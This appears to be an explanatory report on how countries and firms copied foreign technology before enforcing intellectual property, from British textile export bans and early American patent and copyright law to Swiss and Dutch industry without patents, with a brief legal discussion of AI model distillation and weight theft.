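# Copying technology first and protecting it later, from textile mills to frontier AI

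## What copying first and protecting later means

Many countries and companies that now defend their inventions in court built their early industries on other people's inventions. In this copy-then-protect sequence, a country or firm takes a technology from others, improves on it, and later strictly enforces intellectual property, the legal rights over inventions, writings and confidential know-how. The pattern appears in nineteenth-century America, in East Asia after the Second World War and, more recently, among AI companies. People disagree about whether it speeds up or slows innovation, and the effect may differ for the copier and the party copied.

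German makers of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, once sold copies of American models "without the slightest alteration". Some stamped the American builder's name on the copy, next to the word "type" or "model". *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, a history of the trade, treats imitation and even counterfeiting as typical strategies of firms in economically backward countries.

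The United States is a good example of the improving step. European observers ridiculed it as a technological backwater until the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London, where visitors crowded around Cyrus McCormick's grain reaper and Samuel Colt's revolver. Colt assembled the revolver from interchangeable parts. Soon after the exhibition, Britain's Parliament set up a commission to study American manufacturing, as Moser recounts in *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*.

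Americans reprinted British books without permission from independence until the Chace Act of 1891 opened American copyright to foreign authors. In *History and the Debate Over Intellectual Property*, Peng, Ahlstrom and colleagues (2017) call the United States a leading violator of intellectual property rights before that change and a leading champion of them after it.

Scholars disagree about why countries switch from copying to protecting. Peng and colleagues attribute the switch to self-interest. They argue that a country tightens its rules once its economy depends on innovation, and they predict that China will do the same. Manta and Ottervik (2019), in *IP and Knowledge Transfer*, add two outside forces, pressure from countries that industrialised earlier and worry about those catching up. If pressure is the main cause, a country may tighten its rules before it benefits from doing so.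 Economists have built formal models of when strong protection becomes beneficial.

### The rights themselves

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A state grants it to the inventor in return for publishing how the invention works. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, gives the usual term as 20 years in *What is intellectual property?* (2020). The invention must be useful, new and not obvious to someone with average knowledge of the field. A patent applies only where it was granted, so an inventor who files only in France cannot use that patent against a factory in Brazil, although anyone in Brazil may read the published description.

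Copyright covers a particular expression, such as the text of a book, a film or the code of a computer program. It does not generally cover ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts. A rival who writes a new program to do the same job therefore usually does not infringe copyright, but may still infringe a patent.

According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets, the law protects information as a trade secret as long as the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, for instance through confidentiality agreements. Protection needs no registration and has no time limit, but it applies only against dishonest ways of obtaining the secret. A competitor may lawfully buy the product and take it apart to learn the secret (reverse engineering), or discover the same thing independently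 and even patent it.

Inventors choose between patents and secrecy partly by how easily others could work out what they did. Moser measured the share of American inventions shown at world fairs that were patented. In chemicals it was zero in 1851, 5 percent in 1876, 19 percent in 1893 and 20 percent in 1915. She attributes the rise to better chemical analysis, which let rivals find out what was in a product, so secrecy stopped working. In manufacturing machinery, which had always been easy to take apart, the share stayed between 44 and 49 percent. So a country that drops or weakens its patent law exposes some industries to copying far more than others.

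A compulsory licence is government permission to use a patent without its owner's consent, usually for a fee. Brazil and Thailand have used these licences to get cheaper drugs, including some for HIV. The main international rules are in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization agreement that sets minimum intellectual property protection for members. Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) points out that TRIPS lets each state decide the grounds for a compulsory licence, provided it follows set procedures, but that industry and rich countries stridently opposed the first attempts to use this freedom. Public Eye, a Swiss campaigning group, makes the same complaint in *TRIPS flexibilities*, arguing that the right exists in theory but is harder to use in practice.

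TRIPS came into force in 1995 and covers seven kinds of intellectual property, including patents, copyright and trade secrets. The United States Patent and Trademark Office, in *Trade-related aspects of IP rights*, calls WTO membership a package deal because no member can opt out of TRIPS. Developed countries had until January 1996 to comply, and developing countries had until 2000, or 2005 for fields of technology in which they had not previously offered patents. The poorest members got longer, with extensions. Switzerland and the Netherlands did without patents for decades in the nineteenth century, but today only the poorest WTO members can do so. Other members can still enforce intellectual property rights weakly or use the exceptions that the agreement allows.

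### Four acts that people call stealing

The word "stealing" lumps together acts that differ in law and probably in their effects too.

- Imitation that the copier's own law allowed. The country may have no patent law, or the inventor may never have filed there. Some states went further and rewarded imitation. Venice began in 1474 to offer exclusive rights to entrepreneurs who had invented a new technology or merely imported one, and its rulers did not mind which.
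- Breach of contract. Someone gets access lawfully, after promising not to use it in a certain way, and breaks the promise. The terms of use of an AI service, the contract a user accepts in order to use it, are a promise of this kind. A breach can lead to a lawsuit, but it does not automatically become a crime, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains.
- Espionage, which means obtaining secrets by spying, bribery or breaking in. Owners of secrets have long taken leaks seriously: in the seventeenth century the silk weavers of Bologna hanged Ugolino Menzani for sharing the design of a silk-twisting machine with Venetians.
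- Seizure by a state. A wartime law of 1917 let the American government take over German-owned patents and license them to American firms. A peacetime compulsory licence is milder, because the owner keeps the patent and can go on using it.

Espionage is the easiest of these to call theft, and American law does use the term "theft of trade secrets". Whether the others count as theft is disputed, even in court. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a man's conviction for moving bootleg Elvis Presley records across state lines as stolen property. The Court threw out that conviction, holding that copyright infringement "does not easily equate with theft", because the infringer does not take control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. The decision concerned one statute, and Congress could still punish infringement directly. But its reasoning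 fits most copying of technology, because the original owner still has the machine and the knowledge, and has lost some or all of the advantage of being the only one to have them.

In AI, the same dispute involves model weights and distillation. Model weights are the numbers learned in training. With the code to run them, they make up a working AI model, so anyone who broke into a company's servers and copied them would have the model itself. Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another, which requires access to the other model's answers but not its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and American officials have accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation for large-scale misappropriation. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the technique as general-purpose and widely used, and treats its legality as depending on how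 the copier got access and which contracts or statutes applied.

The Institute for Law & AI considers a trade secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current American law. It accepts that distillation often breaches the terms of use, but argues that calling every such breach theft would leave the word without a limit. On that view, distillation should be classed with breach of contract and copying a model's weights with espionage.

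### Why a blueprint is seldom enough

A copier who has the drawings, the patent or even a sample often still cannot build the thing. The copier lacks tacit knowledge, the skill that people hold and that drawings, patents or files do not convey. In the classic study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to.

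Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken in someone who came from one. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work and they gave up. Yet someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

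In a 2021 *Physics Today* interview, Collins described one of the missing pieces. The wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance, which resisted the sudden surge of current the laser needed. People working from the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, while those who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

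Written instructions could also mislead. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. The people who had made the original did not know which details mattered, so they could not have written them down.

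This is a study of a few laboratories and one fairly cheap device, and Collins was careful not to claim that nobody could ever build the laser from print. It seems safer to say that tacit knowledge delays copying than that it prevents it. The delay can be long. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, described Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. Western laboratories failed to repeat them for about twenty years, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. For a copying country, skilled people therefore tend to matter more than documents. The need for tacit knowledge also blurs the line between copying and improving, since a copier who has to rediscover the missing pieces is already doing some research.

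### Two effects that pull against each other

Copying spreads technology and adds competitors, but it can also reduce the reward for inventing. Moser explains that economic theory supports arguments both for and against strong patents. In the basic models, longer patents encourage invention because inventors keep more of what their ideas earn. In other models, stronger patents discourage invention because most inventors build on earlier inventions and have to pay for them or avoid them.

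The American sewing machine shows how patent protection can hinder production and innovation. Elias Howe obtained a patent in 1846 broad enough to cover most commercially viable machines, and after a court upheld it in 1852 he charged other makers $25 a machine, roughly a fifth of the average price. Lawsuits brought production to a halt. In 1856 Howe, Singer and two other manufacturers pooled their patents, charging members $5 a machine and outsiders $15. Gains in sewing speed slowed soon after the pool formed and picked up again after it ended in 1877. Firms outside the pool, meanwhile, put their effort into a substitute technology already known to be inferior.

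Evidence for the opposite effect is harder to find, partly because nobody can count the inventions that people decided not to make. Robert Ransome, an English maker of ploughshares, began to advertise them in Norwich and East Anglia only after he had a patent in 1803, which suggests that protection can help an idea spread. But after the United States introduced patents for plants in 1930, breeders created fewer new roses than before and patented fewer than a fifth of those they registered. Moser concludes that patent rights have discouraged innovation when they were too broad or too strong. Much of the evidence in her review comes from her own research, and she leaves open whether the sewing machine result holds for modern patent pools.

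The effect of copying on innovation also depends on whose innovation is considered. The copier gets technology for less than it cost to develop and gains practice in using it, though local inventors may suffer if the same loose rules let their neighbours copy them. The original developer loses sales and perhaps part of its research budget, but a new rival also gives it a reason to invent faster, so its research could increase or decrease. The world benefits if the faster spread of technology outweighs any slowdown at the technological frontier, the best technology in use anywhere. A small country that copies a large industry may have very little effect on that industry's incentives, but a large copier selling into the same markets could affect them a good deal, and might gain even if the world as a whole lost.

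### How the cases were chosen

The nine cases run from American textile mills to the possible theft of model weights, and they cover all four kinds of taking. Records of the historical cases give some evidence of what happened to the copier and, less often, to the party copied. The report includes the AI cases because the same argument is now going on over frontier models, the most capable AI models.

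Most of the historical copiers did well, but successful copiers are better remembered than failed ones. Irwin (2004) made this objection in a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, in which the economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries got rich with policies they now discourage in others, including taking one another's industrial technology. Chang had looked only at countries that developed. Irwin compared this to a doctor who finds smokers among people with long lives and never checks how many smokers died young. He added that the United States had high literacy, widely held land, stable government and a large internal market, any of which could explain its growth. Irwin was mostly attacking Chang's case for tariffs, but the objection applies equally to copying, although it does not show that copying did harm. The best way to address it is to compare, within a single country, technologies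 that firms could copy with similar ones that they could not.

Some copiers fail. From 1969 the Soviet Union and its East European allies developed the Ryad computers, patterned on IBM's System 360 and 370. They collected IBM's technical information by virtually every means available, and it helped them more than the IBM machines they acquired. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) judged that they had followed the design concepts successfully but had much more trouble with engineering, because they lacked good microelectronics, and with maintenance and software. The agency put them about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It expected the machines they would be using in the late 1980s to match Western models of the early 1970s, a gap of some fifteen years. The Soviet Union and its allies were also committed to keeping future computers compatible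 with IBM's architecture, because their most widely used ones were built on it.

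## The United States and British technology, 1790 to 1891

American cotton spinners in 1790 had few British machines or drawings because Britain forbade their export. Britain also forbade its skilled workers to emigrate to foreign countries, but they kept arriving in America. The Soviet engineers who copied IBM, by contrast, had the documents but lacked much of the skill.

### Britain's bans

Parliament passed the bans piecemeal over about a century. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists textile statutes from 1695 onwards, including a major act of 1718 that also covered the metal trades. An act of 1749 set heavy penalties for luring workers abroad. Between 1774 and 1786 Parliament extended the export ban to machines for working cotton, iron and steel, and to models and plans of them.

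The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, printed the penalties. Anyone who recruited an artisan to work outside the British dominions faced a £500 fine and a year in prison, with both doubled for a second offence. Anyone who exported tools for making woollen or silk cloth was fined £200 and lost the tools. A customs officer who seized such tools kept half of what they fetched at auction. An artisan who went abroad and ignored a British envoy's warning to come home lost his land and goods in Britain and could no longer inherit there.

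Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824. It kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843, although by then the Board of Trade was licensing many exports.

Jeremy concluded from the Board's records that the policy became more contradictory over time and that officials could not enforce it. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, described landing in Boston with his cutlery tools. The American customs officers asked how he had got out of England without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, to the effect that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it. They laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy found few documented cases of such perjury, but people who lied successfully would have left little evidence of it.

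Machines were harder to hide than skills, but customs officers often could not recognise a banned one, as the MP Joseph Hume told the Commons in 1825, according to the UK Parliament record. The best figures on smuggling come from UK Parliament's *Exportation of Machinery*, the record of an 1841 Commons debate. Smugglers charged a premium of 40 to 50 percent on bulky machines, 10 to 25 percent on small ones, and about 25 percent on average for the whole equipment of a cotton mill. One exporter shipped 500 spiral cutters, which trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters" and boasted about it. The premium figures came from machine-makers campaigning for repeal, who had a reason to make the ban look futile. Even so, a 25 percent surcharge on a cotton mill's equipment is about what a stiff tariff would have added.

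When the House of Lords debated repealing the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, Lord Dalhousie called it "literally impracticable and impossible", according to the UK Parliament record. Exporters shipped machines in pieces, none of which was banned on its own. He also thought the ban was creating competitors. Belgium, France and America had started to build their own machines and were selling them to Russia and South America, although these were more expensive and worse than British ones.

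Lord Stanhope, who opposed repeal, pointed out a problem with this argument. If machines were already leaving freely, repeal would not increase exports much, yet the government was promising British machine-makers more foreign business. The ban must therefore have been holding back some exports. Stanhope was probably right about this, and Dalhousie was probably right that the ban could not keep a determined buyer from getting a machine.

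### Slater and Lowell

Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire under a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered frames spun cotton yarn. In 1789 he disguised himself as a farmer and sailed for the United States. He went to work for Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant whose spinning machines did not work properly, and rebuilt them from memory. A local woodworker, Sylvanus Brown, made the wooden parts, and the Wilkinsons, a family of blacksmiths, made the iron ones. By the end of 1790 they were spinning yarn by water power at Pawtucket.

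Slater broke the law on emigration, but he probably did not infringe anyone's patent. Arkwright had lost his British patents by 1785, so by the time Slater left, any British manufacturer could build the frames, and only the bans kept them from foreigners. Slater changed the machines little. He mainly added a way of running a mill in the American countryside, where he hired whole families, including children.

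Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, had moved to Edinburgh for his health. He used letters of introduction to get into mills that were closed to most visitors, and there he studied the power loom, a water-driven machine for weaving cloth. He took no notes, and when a British frigate stopped his ship home during the War of 1812, the frigate's crew searched his luggage twice and found nothing.

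Lowell probably did not carry the whole design in his head, as popular accounts claim. He had only watched the looms, while Slater had spent years working with Arkwright's frames. Lowell therefore had to rediscover much of the tacit knowledge that Slater had brought with him. He did this with a mechanic, Paul Moody, and they had a working loom in 1814. Their main improvement was to organise the factory at Waltham, Massachusetts, so that every step from raw cotton to finished cloth took place under one roof. Moody also patented improvements of his own, and in *Moody v. Fiske* (1820) he sued over one of them, a machine that prepared cotton for spinning. The people at Waltham thus went from copying technology to enforcing patents within about six years, long before the country did.

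Arkwright patented his first spinning frame in 1769 and Edmund Cartwright patented his first power loom in 1785, so the two technologies took roughly twenty and thirty years to cross the Atlantic. The bans were not the only cause of the delay, since the early power looms worked badly in Britain too. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy found that market forces and technical limits also determined which technologies entrepreneurs in the Philadelphia region adopted and when.

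### What Hamilton asked for

Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, wanted the government to pay for this kind of transfer. In December 1791 he sent Congress his *Report on Manufactures*, whose stated aim was to make the country independent of foreign nations for "military and other essential supplies". According to a reference article of the same name, his main proposals were protective tariffs, bans on imports that competed with American goods, and encouragement for inventions.

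Hamilton touched on copying in a less famous passage, which Khan (2010) quotes in *Looking Backward*. He proposed a public fund to pay the travel costs of skilled workers in important trades and to reward people for introducing useful discoveries as well as for making them. Elsewhere in his report he wrote of rewarding those who brought in "improvements and secrets of extraordinary value".

Congress never voted on the report, but it proved useful as a recruiting advertisement. Thomas Digges, an American living in the British Isles, printed 1,000 copies and distributed them in the manufacturing towns of Ireland and England to attract textile workers. The British jailed him more than once. His best recruit was William Pearce, a mechanic who worked on Hamilton's projects and later set up a cotton mill in Philadelphia. George Washington praised Digges for sending over artisans and machines at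 "considerable risk".

Khan mentions a Pennsylvania act of 1788 that fined and jailed anyone who exported machines or tried to lure artisans out of the country. Copying and protection therefore overlapped, since Pennsylvania was guarding its own workshops while Americans recruited from Britain's.

### Patents for foreigners

American patent law treated American inventors very well and foreign ones badly, and it took about seventy years to treat them the same.

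England gave patents to people who brought an invention in from abroad. The first draft of the American patent law of 1790 would have done the same, but the House of Representatives struck out the clause. As a result, only the true inventor of something new to the world qualified for a patent, so an American could not legally patent Arkwright's frame. The Patent Act of 1793 then limited patents to American citizens. Under these rules, nobody could patent most foreign inventions in the United States, and anybody, including Slater's competitors, could use them without paying.

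Practice was looser than the law. The 1793 Act also ended the examination of applications, so until 1836 officials registered patents without checking whether the invention was new. Someone could register a British machine as his own and keep the patent unless it was challenged in court. Some popular histories accuse the government of knowingly granting patents for pirated machines, and it probably did grant some, but the courts could cancel them. By 1832 foreign residents who had declared that they meant to become citizens could also hold patents, and according to Khan a significant number of other foreign inventors petitioned Congress for patents and readily succeeded.

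The U.S. *Patent Act of 1836* opened patents to everyone but set different fees. A citizen paid $30, as did a foreigner who had lived in the country for a year and sworn that he intended to become a citizen. Other foreigners paid $300, or $500 if they were British subjects. A foreign patentee also had to put the invention on sale in the United States on reasonable terms within eighteen months. If he didn't, anyone he sued for infringement could use that failure as a defence. Khan found that the courts applied the rule leniently.

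Scientific American's *Reform of the Patent Laws* (1853) explained the $500 fee as retaliation for Britain's own high fees. The sums fit this fairly well. By Khan's figures, a patent for England alone cost up to about $585, and one that also covered Scotland and Ireland could cost $1,680. But Britain charged its own inventors the same. Moser suggests that the American fees may have helped the country's economy to develop. They probably discouraged foreigners from patenting, which made it cheaper to copy their inventions, and they were highest for inventors at the technological frontier. Both explanations could be true, since Congress could have wanted to punish Britain and ended up making copying cheaper.

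In 1861 Congress abolished the higher patent fees for foreigners, and everyone paid $35. Khan thinks this was easy because American technology was superior and foreigners took out few American patents, so the United States gave up little by treating them equally. But this reasoning is slightly circular for the years before 1861, because the $500 fee itself gave British inventors a reason not to apply.

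### Books

Foreign authors waited thirty years longer than foreign inventors. The Copyright Act of 1790 expressly allowed Americans to reprint books by people who were not citizens. The United States imported far more literature than it exported, so protecting foreign authors would have meant sending money abroad. Senator John Ruggles, who had a large part in the 1836 patent reform, said that American inventors would gain at least as much as foreigners from international patent laws, but that American authors plainly would not gain as much as foreign authors from international copyright.

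According to Peng and colleagues, Charles Dickens complained about American piracy when he visited in 1842, and newspapers that depended partly on reprinting British work called him greedy. Edgar Allan Poe put his name to a textbook on shells that was largely plagiarised from British authors.

Some foreign authors did get paid. Publishers raced to be first with each new British book, and the competition hurt them enough that by the 1840s the leading firms had worked out a custom they called the "courtesy of the trade". One firm would pay the author for early printed sheets, and the others would leave that title alone, which gave the paying firm a private monopoly on it. The leading firms undercut the prices of anyone who broke the custom, as punishment. The courts would not enforce it, and in *Sheldon v. Houghton* (1865) the judge held that doing so would go against the settled policy of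 Congress.

By the late nineteenth century the United States produced more writing than it took from others, and American authors and publishers wanted to sell it abroad. Foreign governments would not protect American books unless the United States protected theirs. Meanwhile, Canadian printers were reprinting American books on a large scale, which infuriated Mark Twain and others. The Chace Act of 1891 gave foreigners copyright, but with a concession to printers' unions and printing firms: a foreign book had to be published in the United States no later than at home, and printed from type set in the United States. Britain had asked for copyright for decades without success, so Peng and colleagues are probably right that domestic pressure mattered more than foreign pressure.

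### Did piracy make America rich?

The historian Doron Ben-Atar, in *Trade Secrets* (2004), wrote that the United States became the world's industrial leader "by illicitly appropriating mechanical and scientific innovations from Europe". Peng and colleagues argue, more narrowly, that refusing to protect foreigners' work was rational as long as Americans mostly consumed other people's work, because the benefits of protection would have gone abroad while Americans paid higher prices. This view has become common in arguments about China. Peter Andreas, a political scientist at Brown University, summed up the American message to China as "Do as I say, not as I did" in Fox Business' *US to China*.

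The main reply comes from Khan, an economic historian, who accepts the case for books but not for machines. Khan (2004), in *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, used copyright registrations, book prices, lawsuits and a large publisher's accounts to show that the United States benefited from piracy. In her account, American copyright was among the weakest in the world, but American patents were the strongest, and patents mattered for industry. History News Network's *The Real History of Intellectual Piracy* makes the same case against people who cite American history to defend Chinese copying.

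The argument for patents is that low American fees let people without much money patent their inventions, and the prospect of selling a patent gave more people a reason to invent. Khan and Sokoloff (2004), in *Institutions and Technological Innovation During the Early Economic Growth*, studied the careers of renowned American inventors and found that the patent system gave a much wider range of social classes access to patents. An inventor without a factory could sell a patent to someone who had one. The U.S. Patent Office recorded 2,108 such transfers in 1845, when only 7,188 patents were in force, and over 9,000 a year by the 1870s. Britain recorded 273 in the year after its 1852 reform.

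The figures on trade in patents are the strongest evidence here, because people do not usually pay for worthless rights. The weakest evidence is the use of patent counts to measure invention. By Moser's count, more than 80 percent of the exhibits at the Crystal Palace in 1851 had no patent, so a country can patent a lot without inventing correspondingly more. For more than forty years, the United States also combined strong patents for Americans with free use of foreign inventions. An American could copy a British machine for free, improve it, and patent the improvement, as Moody seems to have done. The American record alone therefore does not show whether the patents or the free copying was responsible for American invention.

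Spain offers a limited comparison. It sought foreign technology and gave five-year patents to anyone who introduced it. Foreigners took about half of all Spanish patents between 1759 and 1878, but patentees put into use only about a quarter of the patents granted between 1826 and 1878. Spain also developed more slowly than the early industrial countries, so access to foreign inventions was evidently not enough to keep pace with them. But Spain differed from the United States in many other ways, including literacy and the size of the home market, two of the factors Irwin listed for the United States.

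If copying British technology was the main cause of American growth, that growth should have been concentrated in industries where Britain had technology to copy, above all textiles. Khan reports that American productivity rose in all sectors, while Britain's gains were confined to a few. This counts against the piracy explanation, although cheap land and a large market would also raise productivity everywhere.

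The fees of 1836 to 1861 offer a sharper test, because a British inventor paid $200 more than a French one for the same American patent. If the fees made copying easier, British inventors should have patented less than their share before 1861 and caught up afterwards, and American firms in the fields where the British had been strongest should have lost some ground once they had to pay for licences. A researcher would have to separate these effects from those of the Civil War, which also began in 1861. Lehmann-Hasemeyer and Streb's *Discrimination against Foreigners* shows that the German state of Württemberg also deliberately charged foreign inventors high patent fees.

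I think copying explains the start of American industry much better than its later lead. It gave the country a cotton industry sooner and more cheaply than would otherwise have been possible. But McCormick's reaper and the Howe and Singer sewing machines were American inventions, and a country cannot overtake its source by copying alone. There is reasonably good evidence that the United States benefited from pirating books, though how it benefited is less obvious than it seems. WIPO slides cite Khan's finding that pirated European books sold for more than copyrighted American ones, so readers were not simply getting foreign books cheap.

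Less is known about the effect on British inventors. They lost American licence fees for decades, and nobody has counted the inventions this may have discouraged. The clearest British response to American competition was a patent reform that Parliament passed in 1852, after the Crystal Palace exhibition. The reform borrowed from the American system, cut the cost of a patent and replaced several offices with one.

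## Switzerland and the Netherlands without patent laws

Switzerland had no patent law when Britain reformed its patents in 1852, and the Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869. American firms had enjoyed both free use of foreign inventions and strong patents at home, so it is hard to tell which helped them. Swiss and Dutch firms could use foreign inventions freely but had no patents at home. Schiff's *Industrialization without national patents* treats the two countries as the only ones to have industrialised for long periods without national patents, Switzerland from 1850 to 1907 and the Netherlands from 1869 to 1912.

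### Why they went without

Switzerland lacked a patent law partly because the federal government could not pass one without amending the constitution, and voters rejected an amendment in 1882. Industry was also divided. The chemical and textile industries, two of the country's most important, opposed patents because they wanted to keep using processes developed abroad. In 1883 a group of industrialists sent the authorities a pamphlet against patents, quoted in English in Public Eye (2005). They argued that if patents were even remotely as vital as their supporters believed, Swiss industry could not have survived without them, let alone won markets abroad. The group included J. Geigy-Merian of the dye firm J.R. Geigy, a predecessor of the drug company Novartis, which today depends heavily on patents.

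The Dutch had a much longer history of patents. The States-General recorded patents from 1589, for terms of 2 to 50 years, according to *A Short History of Patents in the Netherlands and Europe* by RVO, the government's enterprise agency. Under the 1817 law, people could patent inventions they imported as well as ones they made. Wagenaar and Colvin (2026) found in *Patently Peculiar* that officials in the early years judged applications on novelty and usefulness, and that people from all social classes could get a patent despite the high fees.

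Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830 and kept the same patent law. Wagenaar (2025), in *The patent system of the Netherlands in a Belgian mirror, 1817-1869*, found that the Belgians used their system widely and reformed it in the 1850s, while the Dutch neglected theirs until they abolished it. Moser attributes the abolition to a victory of the free-trade party, and *Patent Abolition* (2019) lists legal, economic, practical and political arguments. These accounts are compatible, since a neglected law has few defenders. Free traders in other countries also regarded patents as monopolies, and in June 1869 *The Economist* predicted that patent laws would probably disappear before long.

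### What firms copied

Some Swiss copying resulted from other countries' patents. In 1859 a Lyon firm patented fuchsine, a bright red dye, and French courts read the patent so broadly that nobody else in France could make the dye by any method. Alexander Clavel, a silk dyer in Basel, began making it there the same year, and his business grew into the chemical company Ciba.

Dutch food makers took nearly all their technology from abroad, including steam-driven bakeries, cream separators and the refrigeration needed for Bavarian lager. They acquired much of it openly, by buying machines or hiring foreign experts. Philips started making light bulbs in Eindhoven in 1891, when foreign lamp patents had no force in the Netherlands.

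The best-known Dutch case is margarine. In 1867 the French emperor Napoleon III asked the chemist Hippolyte Mège Mouriès for a cheaper substitute for butter that would keep longer, partly to feed his army. Nicolas (1970), in *margarine, oliën en vetten*, describes how Mège gave dairy cows only water and found that they lost weight but still produced milk. He concluded that milk fat came from the cow's body. He melted beef fat, cooled it slowly to about 25°C so that the harder part set first, and pressed out the part that was still liquid. He churned this with milk and cream. The early recipes also called for sheep's stomach and cow's udder.

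Mège patented the process for making margarine in France in 1869. According to Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation*, he willingly explained it to visitors because he thought the patent protected him. In 1871 two Dutch butter merchants, Jurgens and van den Bergh, began to manufacture margarine in the Netherlands, where the patent had no force. Accounts differ on whether they were partners who quarrelled or were already rivals who each bought Mège's patent separately in 1872. If they did pay, it was for instruction, since nothing in Dutch law stopped them from making margarine.

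The Dutch firms soon ran short of beef fat and turned to American lard, then to other fats and oils. Van den Bergh also developed a less repulsive margarine and kept the method secret. Jurgens tried chemical analysis and sought information from Van den Bergh's workers, but still could not reproduce the margarine as late as 1905. Jurgens had learned the French process quickly because its inventor explained it. Both businesses later became part of Unilever, which ERIH's *On the Industrial History of the Netherlands* dates to 1929/30.

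Mège lost whatever Dutch licences would have earned him, but this can hardly have discouraged the invention, since an emperor had commissioned it. The more likely harm was that later inventors had a reason to explain less about their work.

### Counting inventions without counting patents

Patent records cannot show how inventive a country without patents was, so Moser used the catalogues of two world's fairs, the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 and the Centennial Exhibition of 1876 in Philadelphia. Each entry gives the exhibitor's name and location and a short description of the exhibit, and exhibitors with patents usually mentioned them.

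Local committees chose the exhibits and had to ask each applicant what was new about the product. Fewer than a third of applicants were accepted. International juries then gave medals for novelty and usefulness, which are a rough measure of quality. Moser classified nearly 33,000 exhibits by industry, and her main comparison uses 11,610 from twelve northern European countries in 1851 and 6,482 from ten in 1876. She counted Switzerland and Denmark as having no patent law in 1851, though Denmark gave some manufacturing processes rudimentary protection. For 1876, she counted Switzerland and the Netherlands as having none. The other countries included Britain, France, Belgium, Austria and several German states.

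At the 1851 world's fair, Switzerland had 110 exhibits per million people, against a median of 36, and won 47 prizes per million, against a mean of 20. Denmark was close to the median, with 37 exhibits per million. Moser found no evidence that patent laws raised the amount of innovation.

Moser found large differences in what people invented. Scientific instruments, a category that included watches, made up 27 percent of Swiss exhibits and 23 percent of Danish ones in 1851, but only 8 percent of British ones. After the Dutch abolished patents, food processing rose from 11 to 37 percent of their exhibits, although her paper also gives the later figure as 33 and 36 percent. She concluded that patent laws affected the direction of innovation more than its amount.

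### Why secrecy drew inventors

Inventors had to weigh a patent's fixed term against the chance that a secret would leak. Suppose an invention earns 1 in its first year and loses a tenth of its value each year after that. Over a 15-year patent it earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁴ = (1 − 0.9¹⁵) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 7.9.

If the inventor keeps the invention secret instead, and the chance of a leak is p each year, it earns on average 1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)). Secrecy beats the 15-year patent only if p is below about 3 percent, and a five-year patent if p is below about 16 percent. Without any patent law, even a poorly kept secret is better than nothing, but inventors will prefer fields where secrets last. Moser's formula favors secrecy somewhat more, because it lets patented inventions go out of date but not secret ones.

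English exhibitors could choose between patents and secrecy, and their choices fit the argument that inventors rely on secrecy when their products are hard to copy. They had patents on 39 percent of manufacturing machines, but on only 9 percent of scientific instruments and 10 percent of food exhibits. Machines were easy to take apart, but twelve experts could not reconstruct the watch springs made by F. Lutz of Switzerland.

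Secrecy also had drawbacks. Several Geneva watchmakers let nobody into their workrooms. In the Vallée de Joux, a group who shared the secret of a watch that struck the minutes agreed to take no apprentices, and kept to this from 1823 to 1840. This protected the invention, but for seventeen years they trained nobody to improve it.

### How far the fairs can be trusted

Exhibits can reflect some secret inventions. The Danish firm Drewsen & Sons, for example, showed paper glazed on a machine of its own without showing the machine. But the catalogues don't show how much a country relied on foreign technology. The committees asked for novelty, and an improved version of someone else's product could qualify, so the Swiss figures may include copied technology as well as original inventions. Moser suggests that the freedom to copy may have made up for weaker incentives to invent at home.

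Her estimate of how patent laws affected the amount of innovation is also imprecise, because she had only 22 observations of countries and every country without patents was small. After she adjusted for population, the estimate was consistent with countries without patent laws having anywhere from about a third as many exhibits as countries with them to nearly 1.8 times as many. The fairs show that a country could be inventive without patents, but they do not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

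The evidence on the direction of innovation is stronger, though the Dutch case is weaker than it first appears. These are Moser's estimates of each industry's share of exhibits, adjusted for population and income.

| Share of exhibits | No patent law, 1851 | Patent law, 1851 | No patent law, 1876 | Patent law, 1876 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments | 28.6% | 7.3% | 18.5% | 6.2% |
| Food processing | 1.8% | 4.0% | 24.3% | 15.8% |
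| Chemicals | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.6% | 9.5% |

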